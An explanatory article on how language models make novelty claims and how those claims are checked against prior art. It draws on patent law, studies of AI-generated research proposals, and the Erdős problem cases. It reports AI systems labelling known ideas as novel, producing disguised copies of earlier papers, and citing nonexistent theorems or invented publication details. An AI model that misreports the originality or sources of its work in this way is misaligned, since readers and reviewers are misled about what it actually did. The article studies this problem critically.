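# Unsupported novelty claims by language models: how they arise, how they are checked against prior art, and how far their confidence can be trusted

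## What would it take to support a claim that something is new?

Language models now propose research ideas, write proofs, draft patent applications and argue points of law, and they often describe the results as new. A novelty claim asserts that nobody disclosed the idea, result, invention or argument before a given date. Everything made public before that date, including patents, papers, books and web pages, is called prior art, a term from patent law. A novelty claim is unsupported if whoever makes it lacks adequate evidence of a search through the prior art, even if the claim turns out to be true.

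A small example comes from the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo start-up Sakana.ai announced in autumn 2024. It uses a language model to think up research ideas, run experiments and write papers. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It labelled one of its ten ideas, "Micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD", as novel, although micro-batching is a well-established technique. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a standard way of training a model by adjusting it a little after each small sample of data, and micro-batching splits those samples into smaller pieces.

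A reader can't check the label by itself, because it comes with no date, no list of earlier papers, and no indication of whether the new part was supposed to be the micro-batching, its use to save energy, or its use in recommender systems. The system had run a search, but it was too weak to support the label. Beel and colleagues attribute the poor novelty judgements to simple keyword searches.

An experiment can show whether micro-batching saves energy. A search of the literature can show whether somebody proposed it earlier, and the AI Scientist's own search determines whether it had grounds for calling the idea new. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a correct proof can be a century old, and a model that calls its ideas new without searching will sometimes be right.

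### A universal negative

Ghareeb and Chang (2025), in *Robin*, describe a group of cooperating AI agents that picked out a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dAMD), a major cause of blindness. The drug, ripasudil, was already in clinical use for other purposes, and they write that it "has never previously been proposed for treating dAMD". That may well be true. What matters here is the form of the sentence, which is a universal negative. With $P$ for the prior art and $X$ for the idea, it amounts to

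$$X \text{ is new} \iff \text{no document or public act in } P \text{ discloses } X.$$

The claim that ripasudil had never been proposed for the disease is about all earlier papers, so no single paper could prove it, though one that had already proposed the drug would refute it.

Patent law counts a very wide range of earlier disclosures against a claim that something is new. Under section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, an invention is not new if someone had already patented it, described it in a printed publication, used it in public, put it on sale or otherwise made it available to the public. The European rule is as wide. *Article 54*, which the European Patent Office (EPO) applies, counts anything made public by written or oral description, by use or in any other way. According to the EPO's *State of the art*, a digest of its appeal rulings, the place, language and age of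 the disclosure do not matter as a rule, so a public lecture given in Finnish in 1962 would count. Both systems also count some patent applications that someone else filed earlier but that were still secret on the relevant date, so even an inventor who had read every public document could not be certain that an invention was new.

Patent laws differ even on what counts as "before." An American inventor can publish an invention six months before applying for a patent without losing novelty, because US law disregards the inventor's own disclosures in the year before filing. Article 54 of the European Patent Convention has no such allowance. A novelty claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a date and a rule for what counts as earlier work.

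Nobody can search all the prior art. The EPO's *Scope of the search*, part of its guidance to examiners, concedes that a search "cannot always be 100% complete" because all retrieval systems are imperfect. Patent law does not require applicants to prove that no earlier disclosure exists. The American statute begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless", and the US patent office's (USPTO's) *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* explains that this wording puts the initial burden on the office. An examiner who wants to reject a claim for lack of novelty has to find the earlier disclosure and give reasons. If a proper search finds nothing, the claim can't be rejected on that ground. A granted patent is therefore evidence that a trained person searched and found no earlier disclosure, which is much weaker than proof but much stronger than a bare assertion. When a language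 model calls its own idea new in a chat window, the claim gets the same benefit of the doubt, but no examiner has searched for earlier work.

An examiner's failure to find anything is useful to other people because the search is recorded. The USPTO's *File Wrapper*, the part of the examining manual that deals with case files, requires a search history to contain the full queries, the names of the databases and files, the date and the identity of the searcher. Naming only the database is improper. One of the manual's sample entries records a gap in the search, noting that the examiner checked every reference in a related application "except for Greek patent to Kam". The stated reason for these requirements is that anyone who later judges the strength of the patent, especially in a lawsuit, needs to know what the examiner searched. Hanlon (2025), in *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP*, told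 American examiners that they must run the office's AI similarity search on every plant and utility application, and that noting the use of an AI tool without its query is also improper. In Europe, the EPO's *Record of search strategy* describes a sheet, attached to every search report, that lists databases, classification symbols and keywords.

A supported version of the micro-batching claim might read: "On 12 November 2024 we ran these six queries on these two databases, read the first fifty results of each, and found no paper that uses micro-batching to cut the energy cost of training a recommender system." A reader could rerun that search, or notice that the queries leave out an older name for the technique. The reader would also want to know the search's recall, the share of relevant earlier documents it finds. An empty result from a search with high recall is much stronger evidence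 of novelty than one from a search with low recall, though how much stronger also depends on how likely it was, before the search, that prior art existed.

### The patent rule: one document, every feature

Knowing where to look does not settle what counts as a match. Patent law has an unusually exact answer. A patent ends in claims, each a single sentence that defines the invention as a set of features, meaning components, steps or properties. Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, give the example of a method for classifying text. Its three features are:

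- $f_1$: converting text into tokens (words or fragments of words);
- $f_2$: applying a neural network to the tokens;
- $f_3$: mapping the resulting embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) into the label space, for instance "spam" or "not spam".

The claim is new over an earlier document if at least one of the claim's features is missing from that document. If a single document discloses every feature, the claim is not new, which lawyers call anticipation. Three imaginary earlier papers show how the rule works.

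| Earlier paper | $f_1$ tokens | $f_2$ neural network | $f_3$ labels | Is the claim new over it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a search engine that compares the embeddings of texts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B: a spam filter built on a neural network | yes | yes | yes | no |
| C: an image classifier that maps picture embeddings to labels | no | no | yes | yes |

Paper A discloses only two of the three features, so it does not disprove the novelty claim, however old and familiar those two features may be. Paper B discloses all three, which is enough to disprove the claim, no matter how many other documents disclose only some of them.

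Papers A and C are the instructive pair. Between them they disclose everything in the claim, and still they do not anticipate it, because neither does so alone. In symbols, anticipation requires the condition on the left, and the one on the right will not do:

$$\exists d\ \forall i:\ d \text{ discloses } f_i \qquad\qquad \forall i\ \exists d:\ d \text{ discloses } f_i$$

The right-hand condition is far easier to meet. For example, the words of a new poem can all appear in earlier books even though the poem itself is new.

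Courts and patent offices apply the single-document rule strictly. The EPO's *State of the art under Art. 54(2)* forbids examiners to combine separate items of prior art when they judge novelty, or even two embodiments within one document unless the document itself suggests combining them. A July 2025 decision of the Unified Patent Court in Paris, summarised in IPPT's *Article 54*, likewise requires one piece of prior art to contain the whole invention, with the same features in the same arrangement. Under the American test, the document must disclose every element, explicitly or inherently, arranged as in the claim, and must also give a skilled person enough information to make the invention without undue experimentation. For example, a 1985 magazine column wishing for a neural spam filter would not anticipate one if it didn't explain how to build it.

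Non-obviousness, which European law calls inventive step, is a separate requirement. A claim that no single document anticipates still fails if its differences from the prior art would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. An examiner may combine documents when judging obviousness, as the EPO's *Combining pieces of prior art* confirms, so papers A and C together might make the text classifier obvious.

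### The looser standard of scholarship

Research papers have no claims in this sense, and no statute defines when a paper is new. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) had to write a definition before they could test any software. They count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation method. An idea is also novel if it combines these in a unique way or applies them in a new field.

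On that definition, the AI Scientist's label could be defended if nobody had used micro-batching to save energy in recommender systems, because the idea could then count as a new application of an old technique. Beel and colleagues took the claim to be about the technique itself and marked the label wrong. Both readings are reasonable, and the label doesn't specify which is meant. Patent law also leaves some room for new uses, but the applicant must state the use. For example, Article 54 allows a known substance to be new for a specific medical use, which is roughly ripasudil's situation.

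Experts who apply the scholarly standard sometimes disagree. Two of the researchers on Shahid and colleagues' team rated 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed partly because they drew on their other knowledge of the field, and partly because the line between "novel" and "moderately novel" was unclear. They then dropped the middle category, adopted the written definition, and considered only the papers supplied with each idea. On a partly new set of 51 ideas, kappa was 0.68, a small gain for such extensive changes, and one based on a small sample and two raters. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one rater had overlooked a detail in a paper. Under the stricter procedure, "novel" also means only novel relative to a handful of retrieved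 papers, which is a much weaker claim than most readers will assume.

Novelty claims are also hard to support because a paper usually makes several contributions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, point out that most papers, including highly regarded ones, are not new in every contribution, and they argue for judging each contribution separately. Their data include 160 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in which a reviewer had objected that earlier work already established one of the contributions. The conference still accepted 62 of them. Some of those objections may have been mistaken, but the number is consistent with ordinary scholarly practice, in which a paper can count as new even if one of its contributions is not. "This paper is new" is then shorthand for several narrower claims, some of which may be false.

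### Four ways for a novelty claim to go wrong

The most familiar failure is that the search misses existing prior art, as with micro-batching. The search may never return the relevant paper, which is a failure of recall, or it may return the paper and the model may misjudge what the paper covers. That judgement resembles a test of entailment, meaning whether one text, if true, establishes another. Liu and colleagues use a graded version, in which a language model rates how far an earlier contribution covers a proposed one, from 1 (unrelated) through 3 (partial coverage, with important details differing) to 5 (full coverage). Rating a paper 3 when it should get a 5 has much the same effect as not finding it.

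Sometimes a model claims something is new without having searched for earlier examples. A model without a search tool has only what it learned in training, which is patchy and stops at a cutoff date. Its claim that "no one has tried this before" then rests on its failure to recall an example. The claim may be true, but supporting it requires a search.

A claim that rests on prior art the model has invented or misdescribed is worse, because it resembles good practice. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Here, the model might present a nonexistent paper as the closest earlier work and carefully explain how the new idea improves on it. It might also cite a real paper but wrongly deny that the paper contains the decisive step. The usual safeguard is grounding, which ties a model's statements to retrieved documents so that a reader can confirm that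 a cited paper exists and see what it contains. Grounding cannot show that the cited paper is the closest earlier work, and even an accurate comparison with the second-closest document does very little to support a claim of novelty.

Finally, a result can be new but narrower than the claim made for it. Suppose the inventor of the text classifier has found a way to assign labels that never appeared in the training data, but claims the three-feature method in general. Paper B defeats that claim, even though it describes nothing of what the inventor found. Broad claims are easy to defeat this way because, in American practice, an earlier document need describe only one example that falls within the claim. Human applicants often overclaim, and the patent system expects it. Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, describe the usual cycle, in which the examiner rejects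 the claim, the applicant amends it, and the examiner compares it with earlier work again. Knappich and colleagues note that the amendment typically adds a limitation to get around the earlier document. For the text classifier, that would be a fourth feature, the treatment of unseen labels. A model's novelty claim in a chat or a generated paper goes through no such cycle unless someone sets one up.

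Even a careful search leaves some doubt, so an honest novelty claim includes a degree of confidence, and it matters how accurate that confidence is. A model is well calibrated if its statements are true about as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, about nine in ten of the ideas it calls new with 90% confidence are new. Calibration is harder to check for novelty claims than for weather forecasts, which can be compared with the weather a day later, because no comparable event confirms that an idea is new, although a single old paper can show that it isn't.

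## How often are research ideas that models call new already published?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had specialists look for earlier papers that would refute the novelty of 50 research documents written by language models. Twelve of the documents (24%) copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the researchers who wrote the earlier work agreed with this finding.

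Ten of the documents were papers that the developers of the AI Scientist had chosen to showcase. Four were sample proposals from an idea generator that Si, Yang and Hashimoto built for their 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Gupta and Pruthi produced the other 36 with the same generator, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

The generator takes a topic, fetches related papers through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, and writes hundreds of short ideas. Only about 138 of 500 ideas per topic were distinct. The generator expands the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranks them in a tournament of paired comparisons. Finally, it checks each proposal for novelty. The model writes search queries until it has 100 papers or has done ten rounds, picks the ten closest papers, and compares the proposal with each in turn. It discards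 the proposal if any of them is substantially similar, which happens to only about 1% of proposals.

The 13 experts were researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most were PhD students or recent graduates. Gupta and Pruthi supplied five fresh proposals on each of twelve topics that matched the experts' specialities, and an expert chose three per topic to examine. Two experts examined the 14 showcased documents. Only papers available by April 2024, the end of Claude's training data, could count as sources. Whenever an expert gave a document a 4 or a 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on the reply.

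| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, score settled by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one to one onto one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A large part of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly novel | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 | 0 |

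The 24% consists of documents with a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Another six documents received these scores, but they remain unconfirmed because their source authors could not be reached. Including them raises the figure to 36%.

The last column can also be used to estimate how often the experts scored documents too high. Gupta and Pruthi sought confirmation only for documents that an expert had given at least a 4, so the source authors must have lowered the six settled scores of 3 and 2. The authors who replied therefore upheld 12 of 18 accusations. If the unanswered cases had split the same way, about 16 documents in total, or 32%, would have had the accusation upheld.

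Patent examiners would be more lenient because they apply the single-document rule. Only the ideas with a confirmed score of 5, 14% of the sample, come close to anticipation, and even an idea drawn from two papers can receive that score.

### The same proposals under different instructions

Si, Yang and Hashimoto seem to have found the opposite earlier, when their reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones. They recruited more than 100 NLP researchers, according to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research tools. The reviewers scored a shuffled set of human and model proposals, including 81 from the model, for novelty, excitement and feasibility. No one had suggested to them that some proposals might be copies.

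One of the proposals they read was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how unsure a language model is of its answers. It scored 5 in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The expert matched it, component by component, to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who agreed with the match. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Si and colleagues' reviewers had not noticed the match.

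The difference in instructions probably explains much of this. A reviewer scoring novelty compares the proposal with the papers they remember. Unfamiliar terminology makes them less likely to recall the right one, so their score measures how new the proposal looks. A reviewer who assumes that an earlier version exists will translate the jargon into ordinary terms and search for the original paper.

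Gupta and Pruthi told their experts the study's hypothesis, asked for evidence to support it, and recommended a mindset that begins "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". They acknowledge that this invites confirmation bias. Their main protection was writing to the source authors, and the study needed it, because a third of the accusations that drew a reply fell below the threshold. They had no similar protection against experts running out of time before finding a source, so they regard their figure as a lower bound. The confirmed cases are solid, especially since anyone can compare the two documents, but the rate is much less certain. In a later audit of novelty checks, Liu and colleagues used more neutral wording and asked annotators whether any of 20 similar papers already did substantially what the idea proposed.

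*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up to Si and colleagues' study, had researchers carry out both human and model ideas, and the model ideas turned out much worse than ratings of the written proposals had suggested. This finding is about quality, and a disappointing idea can still be new, but it suggests that reviewers find it hard to judge a model's proposal from the text alone.

### Why the built-in checks let copies through

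Every document that scored 5 had already passed an automated novelty check. Four of the 36 fresh proposals, or about 11%, were confirmed 5s. Roughly, for every 100 proposals that reached the check, it removed about one and left about eleven close copies. Even if everything it removed was a real copy, it caught only about one in twelve copies. The sample is small and the experts chose which proposals to examine, so the true rate could easily be twice that or half.

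To test detectors on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi needed proposals whose sources they knew, so they had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write a disguised version of each of 480 published papers, 40 per topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the task. They then measured how many of the copies each method detected.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper supplied alongside the proposal | 88.8% | 89.0% |
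| Model's memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| Semantic Scholar search, then comparison | 51.3% | 68.5% |

Two other tools caught nothing: OpenScholar, a literature search system that covers 45 million open-access papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker that many universities use. Gupta and Pruthi tried them on only 36 of the proposals because each test took manual work. Turnitin looks for matching text, so it unsurprisingly missed thorough paraphrasing.

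Both models were good at recognising a copy when given the original, but they could not reliably find the original themselves. If they judged equally well in both settings, the search must have found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's higher score from memory may be an artefact, since it had written the copies.

All 480 proposals were copies, so the percentages measure only how often each method recognized a copy. A program that called every proposal a copy would score 100%. The test does not measure how many original proposals these methods would wrongly reject.

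The test was also easier than real use in several ways. Each copy had exactly one source, which came from the generator's own literature search, so Semantic Scholar could find it. The copies also sometimes kept identifying details. GPT-4o turned *LongRecipe*, a paper about helping models handle long texts, into a proposal called "Contextual Horizons". It renamed every component but kept the paper's numbers, including the single 80-gigabyte processor and the one day of training. Claude caught the copy and cited those numbers as evidence. A proposal that a generator writes in the ordinary way has no results to compare with a source. On the other hand, Gupta and Pruthi allowed only half as many search rounds as the original generator, which will have reduced the number of copies detected.

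Results on the real cases were consistent with this. Given the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did. Gupta and Pruthi had nevertheless recommended OpenScholar to their experts as "sometimes quite useful". Perhaps it works better when a specialist can rephrase the query and read the results critically than when it is given a single fixed prompt.

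More searching doesn't necessarily help either. The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of literature search while writing "DualDiff", a paper on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It still didn't cite Park and colleagues' *Switch Diffusion Transformer*, which uses the same mechanism for weighting the model's parts. Park and colleagues confirmed the overlap, and "DualDiff" scored 5. Asking models to supply citations for their proposals didn't help, because they mostly cited a few famous papers.

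Ideas that mix several papers can also pass a novelty check. Shahid and colleagues point out that Si and colleagues' check considers each retrieved paper separately. In their examples, the check called ideas novel because no single paper was close enough, even though several had similar purposes. Finding sources has since become a separate research problem. The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) records that several teams entered source-retrieval systems in this year's contest at PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics.

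### A small sample and no human baseline

Twelve cases in 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37% if the proposals were a random sample, but they weren't. Gupta and Pruthi found the experts through their professional networks, and an expert choosing three proposals out of five may well have chosen those that looked familiar. The fresh proposals are also all about language models and neighbouring topics, a crowded field where an idea is more likely to have a close predecessor than in medieval history, for example.

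The showcased documents did no better than the fresh proposals. Five of the 14 showcased documents had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 fresh proposals. That difference could be due to chance. Developers presumably showcase their best work, but whatever selection they did failed to screen out these copies.

A bigger gap in the study is that Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any human proposals to examine under the same instructions. Human researchers also reinvent things, and suspicious experts would surely have found overlaps in human proposals too. The 24% therefore measures how often these systems' ideas were old, but we can't conclude from it that the systems are worse than people.

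*IdeaTaste* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds the opposite. It compares proposals by a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 1,136 human papers from 2026 in one field, research on automating research. It checks whether any paper from 2025 or earlier had already stated each document's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The human papers restated an earlier approach or plan many times more often than the model's proposals did, but the rates for problems and motivations were much closer.

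This is real evidence against the idea that models mostly recycle, but it is weakened because the human papers include research groups' follow-ups to their own earlier work, which naturally reuse a method and normally say so. The figure for the model will also be too low if the matching procedure misses methods that have new names, which is how the copies in Gupta and Pruthi's study escaped notice. The model's approaches also seldom matched what human researchers later published in 2026, and some may be new because nobody thought them worth trying.

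### Newer agents

Nobody appears to have repeated Gupta and Pruthi's search for prior work on ideas from 2026 models. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) addresses the same concern, but it bases its expert ratings on Si and colleagues' method.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed look at what newer agents produce. The team chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave the main question of each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote those two papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't copy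 the human answers, which weren't online, but they could consult the rest of the literature.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the reviews as finding "no novel contribution", which is harsher than the reviews were. David Africa, who reviewed a paper about shaping a language model's personality by changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training), gave it 3 out of 4 for originality and wrote that the approach seemed new, though it built mostly on earlier work.

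Viet Nguyen was more critical, and named the prior art. The second paper was about detecting when a model that predicts from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed, and the agent offered a detector as one of its contributions. The detector's description was unclear. Nguyen wrote that it could be read as "exactly" a method that Guillory and colleagues had already published, or as a fraction of one by Pouget and colleagues. The only original part was the choice of internal signals to test, and these didn't work. Nguyen gave the paper 2 out of 4 for originality.

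The agent had some warning of this from a reviewer, a separate instance of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer's final report called the work "off-the-shelf" and said that it largely confirmed what people already believed. In both projects, the agents mostly responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also cited fewer works than the human authors did, with 36 references against 69 in one project and 16 against 52 in the other. Kirgis and colleagues later reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that its paper made no novel contribution either.

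Two research questions are too few to estimate a rate, and stronger models have come out since. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and are co-authors of the study. Some of the core team were also known to doubt that AI will soon automate AI research. Nguyen's objection to the detector doesn't depend on any of this, though, because a reader can compare the detector with the two earlier methods.

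### Drugs and enzymes

Biology has no equivalent of the 50-document study, but it has some individual cases. One involves Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked it for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of Co-Scientist's three suggestions blocked fibrosis in human liver cells, while two drugs Peltz had picked from the literature did not. The published study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, highlights vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

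It is less clear whether the suggestions were new. Google DeepMind writes that "a handful of papers" had already linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis. The company presents finding this link as an achievement, and it is one of literature search, but the suggestion was not new if any of those papers had proposed the drug as a treatment. The developers' wording also differs between versions of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. One version credits the system with identifying "three novel epigenetic modifiers", meaning proteins that affect which genes are active, while another has the same sentence without "novel".

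A result can also be known to some researchers without having been published. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes how Google used such a result to test Co-Scientist. Google gave the system a question that Imperial researchers had already explored in unpublished experiments. The system could not look up their answer, so reaching the same one would count in its favour.

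In September 2026 the same situation arose by accident and caused a row. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents, with only high-level direction from its scientists, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, more modestly reports that 950 agents flagged a repeating DNA pattern around an already known enzyme in a 21-hour run. Anthropic says nobody had catalogued the pattern before.

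Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied within days that his team had already found the pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned of the pattern from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

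*Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) reports that the earlier description was in unpublished doctoral work. If so, it wasn't prior art, and no search of the literature could have found it. Anthropic's narrow claim, that nobody had catalogued the pattern, could then be true even though Claude wasn't the first to see it. The broader claim of a "novel enzyme system" is harder to defend when the enzyme was already known. Other biologists objected that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown.

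## What happened when AI solutions to open mathematics problems were checked against the literature?

Mathematics is a cleaner test of novelty claims than fields where it can take years to find out whether a drug or research idea works, and where doubts about novelty meanwhile get mixed up with doubts about quality. A referee can check a proof line by line, and computers increasingly do this too. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Once mathematicians agree that a proof is correct, the remaining question is whether somebody had already found it.

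In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that a proof that Lean accepts establishes only one exact formal statement. It doesn't establish that the statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new. Some announced proofs are also wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by an internal model, and within days it withdrew three of them because of a shared sign error. Questions of novelty have taken longer to settle than sign errors, which nobody disputes for long once someone has pointed them out.

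Most of the evidence comes from problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and scattered hundreds of questions among them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website, Erdős Problems, that collects these questions and marks each one as open or solved.

### GPT-5 and the ten "unsolved" problems

At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The label implies that nobody has published a solution, but the evidence for it was weaker than many readers assumed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

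That autumn, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT as a way to check the literature. When he entered one of the open problems, it pointed him to a reference that solved it, according to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

The trouble began when people at OpenAI described this in public, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Sellke accurately wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", but he also credited it with "significant partial progress" on the others, which a reader could easily take to mean new mathematics. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, went further, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them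 had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

According to Fortune (2025), Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references that already contained the solutions. Weil's post has since been deleted. OpenAI's own paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), described the results correctly the following month. In their part of the paper, Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems for which they located "previously published solutions" and ten more with partial progress "in the existing literature".

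The false novelty claim in this episode came from an executive, who turned "listed as open" into "previously unsolved". GPT-5 had made no such claim and had named earlier papers, and a better model wouldn't have prevented the executive's error. The episode is also evidence that GPT-5 is useful as a search tool, since it found ten solutions that the site's editor and readers had missed.

### Aletheia's 700 problems

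Feng and colleagues, most of whose senior members work at Google DeepMind, ran the most thorough check of this kind. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave the AI agent Aletheia all 700 problems then marked as open on the site. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning model. It includes a verifier that looks for mistakes in its draft solutions and works in ordinary language, not Lean.

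| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers clear enough for mathematicians to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 |
| Already in the literature | 8 |

The verifier accepted many wrong answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of the answers and set aside another 12 as ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only in a technical sense, because they answered a version of the question, often a trivial one, that Erdős can't have intended. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and nobody had told Aletheia which one the site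 uses.

That leaves 13 useful answers. Five were reports that a solution had already been published, so these involved no claim to novelty. In the other eight, Aletheia produced an argument, but people later found that three of the solutions (to problems 397, 659 and 1089) were already wholly or mostly known. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both arguments Aletheia produced and solutions it found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

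Nine solutions at first appeared to be new. That number fell to five as the team searched the literature and then showed the solutions privately to outside experts. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to disentangling the literature, not to mathematical errors, so checking the proofs would not have revealed it. They found this final investigation, which also covered whether each answer addressed the intended problem, the longest and most laborious part of the project. The team had deliberately waited to announce all the results together. If they had published each result as soon as they were sure of the proof, they would have claimed nine new solutions.

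Even the five remaining solutions are modest. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. The team says the part of problem 935 that Aletheia solved is at the level of a graduate student's exercise and well known to experts. They consider the solution to problem 1051 the best of the five, and it led to a research paper after human mathematicians and AI generalised it. But they judge that none of the five would make a paper alone. In patent terms, most of these solutions might count as novel but fail the test of non-obviousness.

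Some correct arguments also contained false references. For problem 652, Aletheia cited "Theorem 2.1" of a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the team could find no such result. Another paper by the same pair contains a similar theorem with different exponents. For problem 1105, Aletheia invented publication details for a manuscript that is still unpublished. Neither error made the answer wrong, but readers need accurate references to judge novelty.

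Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They searched hard, but earlier solutions could still turn up, and each one found would lower the count. They also think it highly plausible that each AI solution not yet located in the literature was found years ago by someone who didn't consider it worth publishing, or follows as a special case from a more general theorem. An unpublished solution wouldn't be prior art, but a special case is harder to classify, because the general theorem may be in print without anyone having noticed that it answers the question.

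### Three answers that already existed

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, $C_m = \binom{2m}{m}$, which count the ways of choosing half of $2m$ objects. Erdős and Graham asked whether two products of these numbers, with no number used twice, can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number $k \geq 3$

$$C_k \, C_{2k-2} \, C_{8k^2-8k+2} = C_{k-1} \, C_{2k} \, C_{8k^2-8k+1}.$$

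With $k = 3$, this becomes $20 \times 70 \times C_{50} = 6 \times 924 \times C_{49}$. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, since $C_{50}$ is exactly 3.96 times $C_{49}$.

Others then obtained the same counterexample with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Someone later noticed that the question was essentially a problem from a selection test for China's 2012 Mathematical Olympiad team. The Stanford mathematician Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, identifies it as Problem 3 of the first day. One commenter in a web forum discussion of the test had called the problem "too easy". The proof was correct, but a formal check could not show whether the result was new.

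In Problem 333, Erdős asked whether, for every set $A$ of whole numbers with density zero, there is a set $B$ whose pairwise sums include all of $A$, but which has far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ members up to any large $N$. Social media users briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving it, and some believed it was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely alone. But a theorem in a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman, written before Erdős posed the question, implies that the answer is no. Feng and colleagues call the mistake an honest oversight. They could correct it quickly because Aletheia had already answered the question and cited the paper in the last line of its answer.

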